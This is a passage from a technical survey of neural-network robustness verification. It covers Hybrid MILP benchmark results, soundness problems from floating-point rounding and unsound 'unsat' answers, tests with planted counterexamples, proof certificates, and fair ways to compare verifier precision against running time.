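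They set $K$ by hand so that each hidden layer takes about the same time. For the fully connected networks, they use 48 exact neurons when bounding the second layer, 21 to 24 for the third, and fewer for each later layer, down to 1 to 4 for the eighth, then 14 to 17 for the output. For CNN-B-Adv, they use 200 for the second layer, none for the third, and 45 to 300 for the output.

Within each narrow range, the verifier adds another neuron only if its SAS score is above 0.01. This saves time, but it could leave out a neuron like $a_1$, which scores 0 and matters only in combination with another neuron.

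### Results of Hybrid MILP

Liao and colleagues tested Hybrid MILP on the first 100 test images for each of the six hard networks from the previous section. The table shows the percentage of images left undecided and the average time per image. The first column shows the result of the short α,β-CROWN run that Hybrid MILP starts with. Refined β-CROWN is another verifier that uses a MILP solver to bound hidden neurons.

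| Network | Short α,β-CROWN run | Refined β-CROWN | Hybrid MILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5×100 | 57% (6.9 s) | 13% (92 s) | 13% (46 s) |
| Digits, 5×200 | 50% (6.5 s) | 9% (80 s) | 8% (71 s) |
| Digits, 8×100 | 63% (7.2 s) | 21% (102 s) | 15% (61 s) |
| Digits, 8×200 | 56% (6.8 s) | 16% (83 s) | 8% (78 s) |
| Digits, 6×500 | 51% (16 s) | not run | 10% (402 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 22% (8.7 s) | not run | 11% (417 s) |

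The short runs left 299 of the 600 images undecided, and partial MILP proved 234 of these robust. Giving α,β-CROWN 2,000 seconds per image instead would have settled only 21 of them.

The averages include the many images that α,β-CROWN settles within seconds. An image that reaches the partial MILP takes about 70 seconds on the 5×100 network and about half an hour on CNN-B-Adv. On CNN-B-Adv, Hybrid MILP therefore averages 417 seconds, against 373 for α,β-CROWN with its 2,000-second limit, but it leaves 11% of images undecided instead of 20%. On the digit classifiers, Hybrid MILP is more precise than the long α,β-CROWN runs and also faster, by a factor of more than 20 on 5×100.

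The time also depends heavily on the query. For one image on the 6×500 network, a solver call took 1.4 seconds on average at the usual radius of 0.035. At radius 0.1, close to the smallest radius with a known counterexample (about 0.11), it took 45 seconds. Partial MILP still proved that image robust at a radius just below the counterexample's, whereas α,β-CROWN got no further than 0.047 in 10,000 seconds. (The paper prints the proven radius as 1.054, which must be a slip for 0.1054.)

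### Refined β-CROWN

Refined β-CROWN also tightens the hidden bounds before the main search, but it doesn't select neurons. According to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), a MILP solver computes the tightest possible bounds for as many hidden neurons as the time allows, and α-CROWN bounds the rest on a GPU. Branch-and-bound then starts from these bounds.

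On the 5×100 network, it leaves 13% of images undecided, the same as Hybrid MILP, but takes twice as long. Liao and colleagues explain that it can solve the full MILP for almost every neuron in the two five-layer networks. On the eight-layer networks, it runs out of time after a fraction of the neurons and leaves 6 to 8 percentage points more images undecided than Hybrid MILP. They say it can't handle the two larger networks at all.

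The tie suggests that most of the improvement on small networks comes from tighter hidden bounds, however the verifier obtains them. Without the MILP bounds, α,β-CROWN leaves half of the same images undecided after 2,000 seconds per image. Selecting neurons mainly reduces the computation needed for the hidden bounds, which matters more as networks get deeper or wider.

Each image in the table counts for one percentage point, so small differences mean little. Liao and colleagues also reprint results for refined β-CROWN from *Beta-CROWN*, which used the first 1,000 images. On the 5×200 network, refined β-CROWN left 13.7% of the 1,000 images undecided, compared with 9% of the first 100, so the smaller sample seems to be easier. PRIMA, which combines joint constraints with MILP-based refinement, left between 21% and 39% undecided on the four smaller networks in the reprinted results.

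*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) found a similar pattern on other networks. ERAN, a verifier that can use a MILP solver, settled all or almost all of the images in the digit benchmarks and the smallest CIFAR-10 benchmark in under 50 seconds each, outperforming all three branch-and-bound verifiers in the comparison. On the larger networks, the MILP encoding no longer scaled and branch-and-bound did better. These results are independent evidence that MILP solvers can beat branch-and-bound on small networks, but they do not show that selecting a few neurons extends the advantage to larger ones. The main evidence for that is Liao and colleagues' results on 6×500 and CNN-B-Adv.

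### Limits of the evidence

Hybrid MILP handles only ReLU networks so far, although Liao and colleagues expect LayR's treatment of other activation functions to carry over. Users would also have to find suitable values of $K$ for a new type of network, because the published values come from trial and error on the tested networks.

Partial MILP used 20 CPU threads, while α,β-CROWN ran on a GPU with thousands of parallel threads. The comparison of running times is fair for someone who has both kinds of hardware, as Liao and colleagues did, but the ratio of the times would change on another machine.

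Liao and colleagues don't compare Hybrid MILP with GCP-CROWN, which adds cuts to branch-and-bound, because they had no access to the CPLEX solver it needs. They argue indirectly that Hybrid MILP is more precise. In earlier tests on CNN-B-Adv, GCP-CROWN proved 2 percentage points more than β-CROWN, whereas Hybrid MILP proved 9 points more than α,β-CROWN with a long time limit. These gains were measured on different images and with different time limits, so the conclusion is plausible but hasn't been tested directly. They also don't compare against BICCOS, which gets its cuts from the search itself, without CPLEX.

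No other group appears to have published a rerun of Hybrid MILP. It isn't among the 13 tools that Ladner and colleagues list for VNN-COMP 2026, so it has no competition results on shared hardware.

Related methods solve small MILPs to tighten bounds, but divide the work differently. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2024) solves them on overlapping groups of layers, much as LayR does. It reports much tighter bounds than fast propagation and answers to some previously open queries. BaVerLy, the verifier in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, uses a MILP solver to bound neurons in the early layers and to verify several input regions at once. The closest later work on selection is the partial multi-neuron relaxation by Shmuel and Katz, which gives its selected neurons joint constraints instead of integer variables.

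## Checking that a faster answer is still a proof

Most of the methods so far save time by stopping an optimiser early or by solving only part of a problem exactly. A verifier that does either is still sound, as long as it reports the right number and computes it correctly.

### Which number a stopped solver can report

A MILP solver that minimises a safety margin tracks the margin at the best solution found so far and a proven lower bound on the margin of every solution. Suppose it reaches the time limit with a best solution of $+0.10$ and a proven bound of $-0.02$. The property isn't proven, because $+0.10$ is the margin at only one point and the true minimum could be anywhere from $-0.02$ to $+0.10$. More time can only lower the best margin found or raise the bound, and the verifier has a proof once the bound is above zero.

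Solvers also report a solution as optimal once the two numbers are within a small permitted gap, so the verifier should read the bound even then.

Most neurons in a partial MILP are relaxed, so its best solution may have a negative margin even when the network's actual output on that input does not. The verifier has to run the network on that input before it reports a counterexample.

The same rule applies to linear programs. Any feasible dual solution gives a valid bound, however early the solver stops. A solver that works directly on the maximisation approaches the optimum from below. In the four-neuron example, where the optimum is 3.5, it might stop at $x_1=-1$, $x_2=x_3=0$, where the triangles allow $f=1.5$. The bound $f\le1.5$ would be false, because the network reaches 2.

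Dual values are valid only if the multipliers stay in their allowed range, which is why α-CROWN clips its slopes. For example, the line $1.1z$ lies above the ReLU for positive $z$, so it is not a lower bound.

### Rounding errors and solver tolerances

These arguments assume exact arithmetic, but verifiers on GPUs often use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives a simple example of the error this can cause. In 32-bit arithmetic, $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ comes out as 0 instead of 1, because the format has no number between $2^{24}$ and $2^{24}+2$. A verifier that computed an upper bound this way would report an upper bound of 0 for a quantity that equals 1.

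Directed rounding prevents this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The sum $2^{24}+1$ then becomes the interval from $2^{24}$ to $2^{24}+2$, and the final result is $[0,2]$, which contains the correct value.

This protection can make verification much slower. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot tested several verifiers on nine queries from SAT ReLU, a benchmark whose answers are known in advance. They turned attacks off and allowed five minutes per query. The verifier PyRAT answered one query in its CPU mode, which uses directed rounding. Its GPU version can't control rounding because PyTorch doesn't support it. That version answered three queries but got two wrong, declaring properties proven that have counterexamples. α,β-CROWN made the same two mistakes on a CPU and one of them on a GPU. Tsao and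 Talbot's own solver, JET, uses directed rounding on a GPU. It made no mistakes, but it found only two counterexamples and proved no properties.

These results are preliminary, and the paper attributes them to rounding without ruling out other bugs. The benchmark is also unusually sensitive to small errors. Its networks encode logical formulas, and an input is a counterexample only if every coordinate is 0 or 1. To enforce this, the benchmark requires a counterexample to make one output zero or negative, and that output is positive whenever any coordinate is not 0 or 1. By continuity, the output is exactly 0 at a counterexample, so even a tiny upward error can hide the counterexample. Ordinary robustness queries rarely come so close to the threshold. α,β-CROWN made no mistakes on this benchmark in the 2025 competition, where it ran with attacks and a MILP solver switched on.

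MILP solvers introduce numerical errors too, because they accept small violations of the conditions a solution should satisfy, typically up to about $10^{-6}$. Violating one of the network's constraints does not harm a proof, because it only makes the relaxation slightly larger. A violation in the dual is more serious, because the multipliers may no longer give a valid bound. If the solver ignores a coefficient of $10^{-6}$ on each of 3,000 variables with values up to 10, the bound can be wrong by 0.03.

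For a linear program, a verifier can repair this by using directed rounding to recompute the bound from the solver's multipliers. Every neuron has a finite range, so the verifier can also bound the effect of the leftover coefficients. For a MILP, it would need multipliers for every subproblem the solver closed, which commercial solvers don't normally provide. Szász and colleagues add that the heuristics in these solvers can break soundness.

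### The network that actually runs

Directed rounding gives sound bounds on the exact mathematical network. But the deployed network also rounds, and its output depends on the order of operations. If a verifier evaluates the sum above as $2^{24}-2^{24}+1$, no rounding occurs and the interval is $[1,1]$. A deployed network that adds the terms in the original order outputs 0, which is outside the interval. On parallel hardware, the order can change between runs.

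In 2020, Jia and Rinard found inputs that contradict the robustness claims of a complete verifier (*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*). Szász and colleagues later built networks with hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular precision or order of operations, and all the verifiers they tested missed it. They know of no verifier that is sound when the order of operations can vary, but they mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative because its rounding errors can be bounded.

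If nobody has tampered with a network, a proven margin well above the usual rounding error makes it unlikely that rounding will change the prediction. A backdoor can change the prediction despite any such margin, and exact verifiers are just as vulnerable to this as intermediate ones.

### Samples presented as proofs

Some programs are unsound by design. In VNN-COMP, the answer "unsat" means that no counterexample exists. Ladner and colleagues reproduce the developers' descriptions of the 2026 entries, and in two of these the developers disclose that an "unsat" answer may not be a proof.

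SobolBox samples inputs and uses optimisation to search for the largest and smallest outputs. If the range it finds satisfies the property, it returns "unsat". But the true range may be wider, because the search can miss more extreme outputs. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". The 2026 results list 204 of them and only two incorrect results of any kind. Many of the 204 properties are probably true, but SobolBox didn't prove any of them.

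The other entry, NNV, normally computes sound bounds but can also use conformal prediction. This method runs the network on random inputs and estimates a range that will, with a chosen probability, contain the output for another random input. NNV's developers say the method scales better to large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. NNV's successor, n2v, has a similar option. The published totals don't separate conformal prediction answers from proofs.

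In the four-neuron example, the claim $f<1.98$ is false because the network reaches 2, but it holds for about 99.5% of inputs drawn uniformly from the box. It would be correct to say that the claim holds with at least 99% probability, but an attacker could still choose an input from the remaining 0.5%.

### Networks with planted counterexamples

Verifiers can also have ordinary software bugs. Most benchmarks are bad at revealing them, because nobody knows the right answer to a query that no program can refute. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using networks trained to have counterexamples that attacks don't find.

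They used small networks with 10 to 75 inputs and two classes. For each selected input, they picked a random point near the corner of the surrounding box and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin. At the same time, they trained it on adversarial examples so that it would classify the rest of the box correctly. They then discarded every planted counterexample that a strong attack could find, including PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. They also included 260 ordinary queries so that developers can't assume every property is false.

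With 100 seconds per query, three verifiers claimed to have proven false properties:

| Verifier | Type of network | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | Average pooling | 10 of 20 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | Average pooling | 7 of 20 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | Average pooling | 10 of 20 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | Average pooling | 4 of 20 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | Tanh | 10 of 18 |
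| Marabou, 2023 version | Vision transformer | 19 of 20 |

The first two verifiers failed because both used auto_LiRPA, a library with a bug in its handling of average pooling, which replaces each small window of values with its mean. The code treated neighbouring windows as if they never overlapped, so it computed wrong bounds without warning when they did. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Marabou's developers suspected that its connection to an external solver caused its failure, but the exact cause remains unknown.

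PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou produced no false proofs. However, neither supports the vision transformers, and neither could prove any of the ordinary average-pooling queries. A verifier that proves very little will pass this test whether or not it has bugs.

To see how sensitive the benchmark is, Zhou and colleagues deliberately added bugs to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and tested them on four of the networks. In one experiment, they shrank the input box and all the hidden ranges. The first false proof appeared only when they shrank them by 26% to 50%, depending on the network and verifier. In another, they randomly discarded new subproblems during branch-and-bound, and had to discard at least 38% before the benchmark exposed the bug. It would therefore have missed a bug that discarded a third of new subproblems, although they present these results as evidence that the benchmark works.

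The likely reason is that the remaining problem is still hard. Shrinking the box by 5% excludes the planted points, which lie close to its edge, but the verifier must still prove the property for the rest of the box within 100 seconds, and the training makes this difficult. The benchmark therefore has little chance of detecting rounding errors, which are far smaller than this shrinkage. But it takes only 13 hours at most to run for one verifier with one configuration.

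### Comparing sampled runs with computed bounds

A more direct way to find wrong bounds is to run the network on sample inputs and check that every neuron's value lies within its computed range. A single value outside its range reveals an error and the layer where it occurs. ACT, another of the 2026 entries that Ladner and colleagues describe, includes such a check. Each sample needs only one run of the network, so the check takes little time compared with verification.

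Testing with random inputs can miss small errors, because those inputs rarely push a neuron to its extreme values. In a branch-and-bound subproblem, the inputs must also satisfy the split constraints, and such inputs may be hard to find.

The check needs more care for some intermediate methods, such as INVPROP and BICCOS, because only counterexamples have to satisfy the constraints they compute. A simple check would wrongly report a bug when an ordinary input violates one of these constraints. Only a real counterexample could test them, and there are none if the property is true.

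### Agreement between verifiers

Running several verifiers on the same queries can reveal an error when their answers differ. If one reports a proof and another a counterexample, the VNN-COMP organisers run the network on the proposed counterexample to decide which is right. Agreement is weaker evidence, since α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT gave the same false answers because they shared a library. In 2023, Marabou reported proofs for every query in a vision transformer benchmark, and no participant found a counterexample that contradicted it. The organisers only later learned that these results were unsound. An intermediate method matters most on queries that no other program can settle, so other verifiers can't expose its errors there.

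Rounding complicates checking a counterexample. Before 2026, the organisers accepted counterexamples that violated the specification's constraints by up to a small tolerance, so even a true property could have an accepted counterexample. In the four-neuron example, the property $f<2.00005$ is true, but the input $x_1=1$ gives $f=2$, which is only 0.00005 below the threshold for a counterexample. With a tolerance of 0.0001, one program could prove the property and another could refute it, and both answers would count as correct.

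In 2026, the organisers therefore stopped relaxing the specification. Ladner and colleagues explain that the input must now lie exactly within the specified region, and that the organisers compute its output with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. If the output also exactly meets the conditions for a counterexample, the counterexample is valid and can show that another program's proof is false.

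The organisers kept an absolute tolerance of 0.0001 for the output, but only to avoid penalising small differences in arithmetic. A counterexample that needs this tolerance still counts as a correct answer for the program that found it, but it can't be used against another program's proof. The reference run also uses floating-point arithmetic, so borderline cases may still depend on the software version.

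### Certificates that another program can check

A verifier can also write down its proof so that a separate, simpler program can check it. To certify $f<3.2$ in the four-neuron example, it would record the split on $a_3$ and the lines it used in each half. For $x_3\ge0$, these give

$$f\;\le\;\frac{x_1+x_2+2}{2}+\frac{x_1-x_2+2}{2}+x_3-x_3\;=\;x_1+2\;\le\;3.$$

For $x_3\le0$, both terms in $x_3$ become 0 and the bound is the same. The checker confirms that the two halves cover the whole box, that each line is valid, and that the sums are right. It can use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. The check doesn't depend on the verifier's branching rule, neuron selection or optimiser, because these only affect how the verifier found the proof.

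The certificate grows with the search, since the checker has to confirm a bound for every leaf. In a deep network, it must also cover the bounds on hidden neurons. This would be especially demanding for partial MILP, which can solve two MILPs per hidden neuron, each with its own search tree. A correct certificate doesn't establish that the verifier translated the network and the property into the right constraints, unless the checker repeats the translation independently. It also doesn't account for rounding in the deployed network.

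Some verifiers can already produce certificates. Zhou and colleagues point out that the method they cite works with only one verifier. VNN-COMP doesn't yet require certificates, but Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal.

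## Measuring precision against running time

All the methods described so far take longer to run in order to be more precise, and a user has to decide whether the added precision is worth the extra time. The usual measures can make the same method look good or bad, depending on what they leave out.

### Queries settled over time

The most informative record is a curve of how many queries a verifier has settled over time. A single time limit gives only one point on this curve, and the curves of two methods can cross. When Shmuel and Katz tested Marabou, the version with DeepPoly was ahead at first on most networks because it settled the easy queries faster, but the version with joint constraints on a few neurons later overtook it. A study with a short time limit could have ranked the DeepPoly version higher.

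The curve counts both proofs and counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 queries in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026, 1,182 of them with counterexamples. Attacks find many of these counterexamples, and a better relaxation does little to help an attack. A study of relaxations should therefore plot the proofs separately.

The share of images proved robust also depends on which images are counted. On the 5×100 digit classifier, α,β-CROWN proved 40 of the 100 images robust in 2,000 seconds each. The network misclassified one image and attacks found adversarial examples for nine others, so at most 90 proofs were possible. Counting only those 90 images raises the share from 40% to 44%.

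### How much of the gap a bound closes

A query counts as settled only once the bound passes the threshold, so the curve doesn't register partial progress. Researchers therefore also measure how far a method moves the bound. If $b_0$ is the bound from a cheap method, $b$ the bound from a more precise one and $f^*$ the true maximum, then

$$\text{gap closed}=\frac{b_0-b}{b_0-f^*}.$$

In the four-neuron example, the true maximum is 2. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 5, and linear propagation with a lower slope of 0 or 1 gives 4.

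| Method | Bound | Gap closed from 4 | Gap closed from 5 | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles, best slopes | 3.5 | 25% | 50% | none |
| $a_3$ exact | 3 | 50% | 67% | $f<3.2$ |
| $a_1$ and $a_2$ joined | 2.5 | 75% | 83% | $f<3.2$, $f<2.7$ |

Starting from an upper bound of 4, a method has to close more than 40% of the gap to prove $f<3.2$, more than 65% for $f<2.7$ and more than 90% for $f<2.2$. None of the three methods proves the last property, although one closes three quarters of the gap. The table also shows that a weaker starting point makes every method look better.

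On hard queries, where nobody knows the true maximum, the best value an attack has found can replace it. This value is never above the true maximum. If it is below, it overstates the gap and understates the fraction that the method closes. The error can be large. If an attack on the four-neuron network got stuck at $f=0$, the bound of 2.5 would appear to close 37.5% of the gap instead of 75%.

Averaging makes the measure harder to interpret. For one CIFAR-10 image, Liao and colleagues list how far partial MILP is from ruling out each of the nine other classes, with negative numbers for those it has ruled out. With 14 exact neurons, one class is still at $+0.64$, so the image remains undecided even though the average is $-3.16$. In another test on the same image, the distance was still $0.315$ with 60 exact neurons, after 281 seconds. Averages over a hidden layer, such as the range widths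 in the tests of neuron selection, are even less directly related to whether the image can be verified.

The gap is still useful when developing a method because it shows a difference on every query, including those that no method settles. A tighter bound can also save work later, for instance by reducing the number of branch-and-bound splits. But a claim that a method proves more properties must be supported by a count of the properties it proves.

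### The cost of one more settled query

Suppose method A settles $n_A$ queries in total time $T_A$, and method B settles $n_B$ of the same queries in total time $T_B$. If B settles more, each additional query costs

$$\frac{T_B-T_A}{n_B-n_A}.$$

The totals include the time spent on queries that a method fails to settle. For example, raising α,β-CROWN's limit on the 5×100 network from 10 to 2,000 seconds increases the mean time per image from 6.9 to 1,026 seconds. Over 100 images, this adds about 101,900 seconds and settles seven more images, or about 14,600 seconds per additional image. That is about seven times the limit for a single image, because the verifier also runs for 2,000 seconds on each of the 50 images it never settles.

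The table below repeats this calculation for all six hard networks in the tests by Liao and colleagues, in seconds per additional settled image. The baseline in each row is the short α,β-CROWN run that Hybrid MILP uses on that network. Refined β-CROWN doesn't begin with this run, so its column shows the time per additional image when it replaces the run.

| Network | Limit of the short run | α,β-CROWN, 2,000 s | Refined β-CROWN | Hybrid MILP |
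|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5×100 | 10 s | 14,600 | 190 | 89 |
| Digits, 5×200 | 10 s | 23,100 | 180 | 150 |
| Digits, 8×100 | 10 s | 23,100 | 230 | 110 |
| Digits, 8×200 | 10 s | 53,800 | 190 | 150 |
| Digits, 6×500 | 30 s | 98,600 | not run | 940 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 30 s | 18,200 | not run | 3,700 |

On the digit classifiers, Hybrid MILP takes less than a hundredth as much time per additional result as a longer α,β-CROWN run. On CNN-B-Adv, its advantage is only a factor of five. Refined β-CROWN takes between 1.2 and 2.2 times as long as Hybrid MILP per additional image on the four networks where Liao and colleagues report results for it, so their conclusion that all alternatives to partial MILP are more than ten times slower on hard queries doesn't hold for this method.

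The figures for CNN-B-Adv are approximate. With 20 images undecided after 2,000 seconds each, the mean should be at least 400 seconds, but the paper gives 373. The longer run also settled only two more images. If it had settled one or three, the extra time per additional image would have been 36,400 or 12,100 seconds. On 5×100, the methods differ so much that a few images more or less wouldn't matter.

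The running times are also hard to compare directly because the additional time is GPU time for α,β-CROWN and CPU time for partial MILP. One option is to compare them by price. On 5×100, the two methods would be equally expensive if time on 20 CPU threads cost about 160 times as much as the same time on the GPU. On CNN-B-Adv, they would be equally expensive if it cost five times as much.

The running time per additional image settled also depends on which time limits are compared. On CNN-B-Adv, raising α,β-CROWN's limit from 10 to 30 seconds settles six more images at 73 seconds each, while raising it from 30 to 2,000 seconds settles two more at 18,200 seconds each. On 8×100, raising the limit from 30 to 2,000 seconds settles no more images, so the time per additional image is undefined. Reporting only the 2,000-second limit makes branch-and-bound look wasteful, although most of the wasted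 time comes from the choice of limit.

The early-stopping experiment by Kaulen and colleagues gives a similar figure for a much larger set of queries. Letting α,β-CROWN run to its full limit on 11 benchmarks took about 255 more GPU-hours than stopping the runs that a classifier considered hopeless, and settled 17 more queries. Each of these cost 15 GPU-hours, although no run was allowed more than ten minutes. (This leaves out the cost of training the classifier.)

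A method that takes little time per additional query isn't always the right choice. Someone who needs one particular proof may be willing to wait 18,200 seconds for it, while someone estimating a network's overall robustness may be content with the results that can be computed quickly.

### Averages that leave out the failures

Many papers report a verifier's mean time over the queries it solved. This penalises a method for solving hard queries, because each one raises its average, while queries it fails to solve are left out. Shmuel and Katz report such averages for their LeakyReLU network with 14 layers of 28 neurons. Marabou with DeepPoly solved 26 of 36 queries in 16 seconds on average. With partial multi-neuron relaxation, it solved 29 in 1,321 seconds on average, which makes it look about 80 times slower.

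Both versions also ran on the queries they couldn't solve, for up to 14,100 seconds each. Counting these at the full limit gives the mean over all 36 queries:

$$\frac{26\cdot16+10\cdot14{,}100}{36}\approx3{,}930\text{ s},\qquad \frac{29\cdot1{,}321+7\cdot14{,}100}{36}\approx3{,}810\text{ s}.$$

The version with joint constraints solved three more queries in slightly less total time.

The original averages can also understate an advantage. On the LeakyReLU network with eight layers of 100 neurons, the averages over solved queries are 501 seconds with DeepPoly and 294 with joint constraints. Over all 100 queries, they are about 9,610 and 570, because DeepPoly left 67 queries unsolved and joint constraints left only two. Over the whole test set of 344 queries, Shmuel and Katz report a 17% reduction in mean time. The reduction is 63% when unsolved queries are counted at the time limit.

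Counting a failed query as if it took exactly the time limit is a compromise. The query may have needed another minute or another year, and the average depends on the limit. Some solver competitions count each failure as twice the limit to give more weight to solving a query. On the 14×28 network, this gives averages of about 7,850 seconds for DeepPoly and 6,550 for joint constraints, which makes joint constraints look clearly better instead of barely better.

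Another common approach compares times only on queries that both methods solve. This compares speed fairly on easy queries, but it discards any query that the more precise method solves and the other doesn't. It's best to also report the number of queries that only one method solved.

### What a fair comparison needs

The first requirement is that all methods get the same queries. Published results often don't meet it, as in the indirect comparison of Hybrid MILP with GCP-CROWN.

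Methods should be compared on hardware of equal cost. VNN-COMP lets each team choose among three equally priced cloud machines: one with 64 virtual processors and no GPU, one with 32 and a newer GPU, and one with 8 and an older GPU. In 2026, ten of the 13 tools ran on the 32-processor machine and the other three on the one without a GPU. A partial MILP that relies on processor cores and a branch-and-bound verifier that relies on a GPU could each use the machine that suits it.

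Tuning is harder to equalise. Liao and colleagues, for example, tuned partial MILP on their test networks but used published settings for α,β-CROWN. In their tests, α,β-CROWN settled only half of the images. Kaulen and colleagues also have a benchmark named after a 5×100 network, on which it settled 868 of 960 queries with a limit of 600 seconds, less than a third of the limit Liao and colleagues used. The two groups may have used different radii, but the configuration can also matter a great deal. Refined β-CROWN, a version of α,β-CROWN that runs with a MILP solver, left only 13% of the images in the tests by Liao and colleagues undecided. A comparison should therefore name the configuration as well as the verifier, and tune every method for the same number of hours on queries that aren't part of the test.

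A complete verifier can be stopped early, so an intermediate method should be compared with one given the same running time. Liao and colleagues ran the full MILP encoding with various time limits between 100 and 2,000 seconds. On the hardest output of one CNN-B-Adv image, partial MILP reached better bounds more than ten times faster. Both methods started from hidden-layer bounds that partial MILP had already tightened, so this test covers only the last step of partial MILP. The comparison with α,β-CROWN at 10, 30 and 2,000 seconds covers the whole method and is more demanding, because α,β-CROWN is a stronger verifier than full MILP.

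Because both methods run on the same queries, a statistical test should pair their results by query and use only the queries that exactly one method settles. If the methods were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that settles such a query.

The published totals for CNN-B-Adv are just enough for a paired test. Hybrid MILP starts from the 30-second run, which leaves 22 images undecided, and settles 11 of them. The 2,000-second run settles two of the 22, assuming it also settles everything the shorter run did. If Hybrid MILP also settles those two, the methods differ on nine images, all settled only by Hybrid MILP. If it settles neither, they differ on 13, with 11 settled only by Hybrid MILP and two only by the longer run. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of 0.4% in the first case and 2.2% in the second. Treating the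 results as coming from separate sets of 100 images would give about 8%, and the difference might then be dismissed as chance.

On the 8×100 network, Hybrid MILP leaves 15 images undecided and refined β-CROWN leaves 21, but these totals aren't enough to determine the probability. If every disagreement favours Hybrid MILP, the count is 6 to 0 and the probability is 3%. But the count could also be 10 to 4, which gives a probability of 18%. Only results for each image would show the actual count.

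The test also assumes that the queries are independent. Many queries about the same image, as in some of the experiments by Shmuel and Katz, provide less evidence than the same number of queries about different images.

### Running several methods in sequence

A user doesn't have to choose one method for all queries. A sequence can start with a cheap method and pass on whatever it leaves undecided. Suppose method A takes time $c_A$ and succeeds with probability $p_A$, and likewise for B. Running A first takes an expected time of $c_A+(1-p_A)c_B$, and running B first takes $c_B+(1-p_B)c_A$. The first is smaller if

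$$\frac{c_A}{p_A}<\frac{c_B}{p_B}.$$

The method that takes less time per settled query should go first. This rule assumes that the second method succeeds equally often whether or not the first has failed, which is rarely true of verifiers. In the four-neuron example, treating $a_3$ exactly proves one of the three properties, but it adds nothing on its own if joining $a_1$ with $a_2$ has already proved $f<3.2$ and $f<2.7$. If the second method keeps the joint constraint from the first, the bound falls to 2, which proves $f<2.2$ as well.

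The relevant measure is therefore the success rate on queries that earlier methods leave undecided. On the 5×100 network, α,β-CROWN with a 2,000-second limit settles half of all images, but only 7 of the 57 (12%) that its 10-second run leaves undecided. Partial MILP settles 44 of the same 57 (77%). On CNN-B-Adv, the long run settles 80% of all images but only 9% of those left undecided by the 30-second run, while partial MILP settles half of that remainder.

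The same figures can help estimate when to switch from α,β-CROWN to partial MILP. The next table compares the running time per additional image when α,β-CROWN continues from 10 to 30 seconds with the running time when partial MILP is used instead.

| Network | α,β-CROWN, from 10 s to 30 s | Partial MILP | Limit used in Hybrid MILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5×100 | 600 s | 89 s | 10 s |
| Digits, 5×200 | 350 s | 150 s | 10 s |
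| Digits, 8×100 | 260 s | 110 s | 10 s |
| Digits, 8×200 | 1,120 s | 150 s | 10 s |
| Digits, 6×500 | 480 s | 940 s | 30 s |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 73 s | 3,700 s | 30 s |

Partial MILP takes less time on the first four networks, so switching to it after 10 seconds is better. On the last two, letting α,β-CROWN continue is better. Liao and colleagues chose the time limits by network size alone, but their choice agrees with this calculation in all six cases. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because α,β-CROWN settles only one to six images per network in the extra 20 seconds. These images may also be easier than average for partial MILP.

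Running partial MILP first would make little sense because it has to bound every hidden neuron, even when the query is easy. Liao and colleagues point out that this fixed work accounts for most of the running time on those queries.

Several verifiers have a sequence built in. According to its developers' description in the report by Ladner and colleagues, NNV works as follows:

1. It runs the network on a fixed number of sample inputs to look for a counterexample.
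2. If it finds none, it computes a loose over-approximation of the possible outputs.
3. If this doesn't prove the property, it computes a tighter one.
4. If that fails too, it uses exact analysis where possible, until it has an answer or runs out of time.

NNV's developers choose a different starting method for some benchmarks, depending on the benchmark's complexity. Another verifier, nnenum, also combines several levels of approximation with an exact method, so it remains complete. The report doesn't include the number of queries each stage of these tools settles or the time each stage takes, so readers can't judge whether the stages are in the best order or whether any could be left out.

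Another entry, SuperSimple, gives a rough idea of what the fast stages can do alone, because it runs only PGD, CROWN and α-CROWN, in that order. In the regular track, it found 1,007 counterexamples and proved 544 properties, compared with 1,182 and 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. That is about 85% as many counterexamples but only 27% as many proofs, so more precise methods have the most room to improve on proofs. These ratios aren't exact success rates, because SuperSimple had 14 incorrect results and has results for only 17 benchmarks, against 24 for α,β-CROWN.

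### Verifiers that complement one another

Two verifiers that each settle half of the queries can together settle all of them if the halves don't overlap, but running both wastes time if they settle the same half. In a 2024 evaluation of many verifiers, König and colleagues found that they do complement one another and that none was best on every query. Kaulen and colleagues, who cite this evaluation, add that running times can vary drastically with both the query and the verifier, for reasons that nobody understands well.

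VeriNet and Oval are two verifiers that, like α,β-CROWN, use branch-and-bound. In the reported results, which of the two settled more queries depended on the benchmark. VeriNet settled 580 on the 5×100 benchmark and Oval 430, while on a small convolutional network Oval settled 958 and VeriNet 931. α,β-CROWN settled more than either on both benchmarks, so these totals alone give no reason to run all three.

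A more direct measure is the number of queries that only a given verifier settles. On the 5×100 network, nnenum proved nine more images robust than α,β-CROWN did, so it must have proved at least nine that α,β-CROWN missed. But partial MILP proved far more of the images that α,β-CROWN missed. A verifier that settles queries another one misses may therefore add nothing to a sequence that already contains a third.

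Precision settings can complement one another in the same way. In the tests by Shmuel and Katz, joint constraints for nearly all neurons were useless on some networks but beat the partial method on one. Someone with a mixture of such networks would do best to use both settings.

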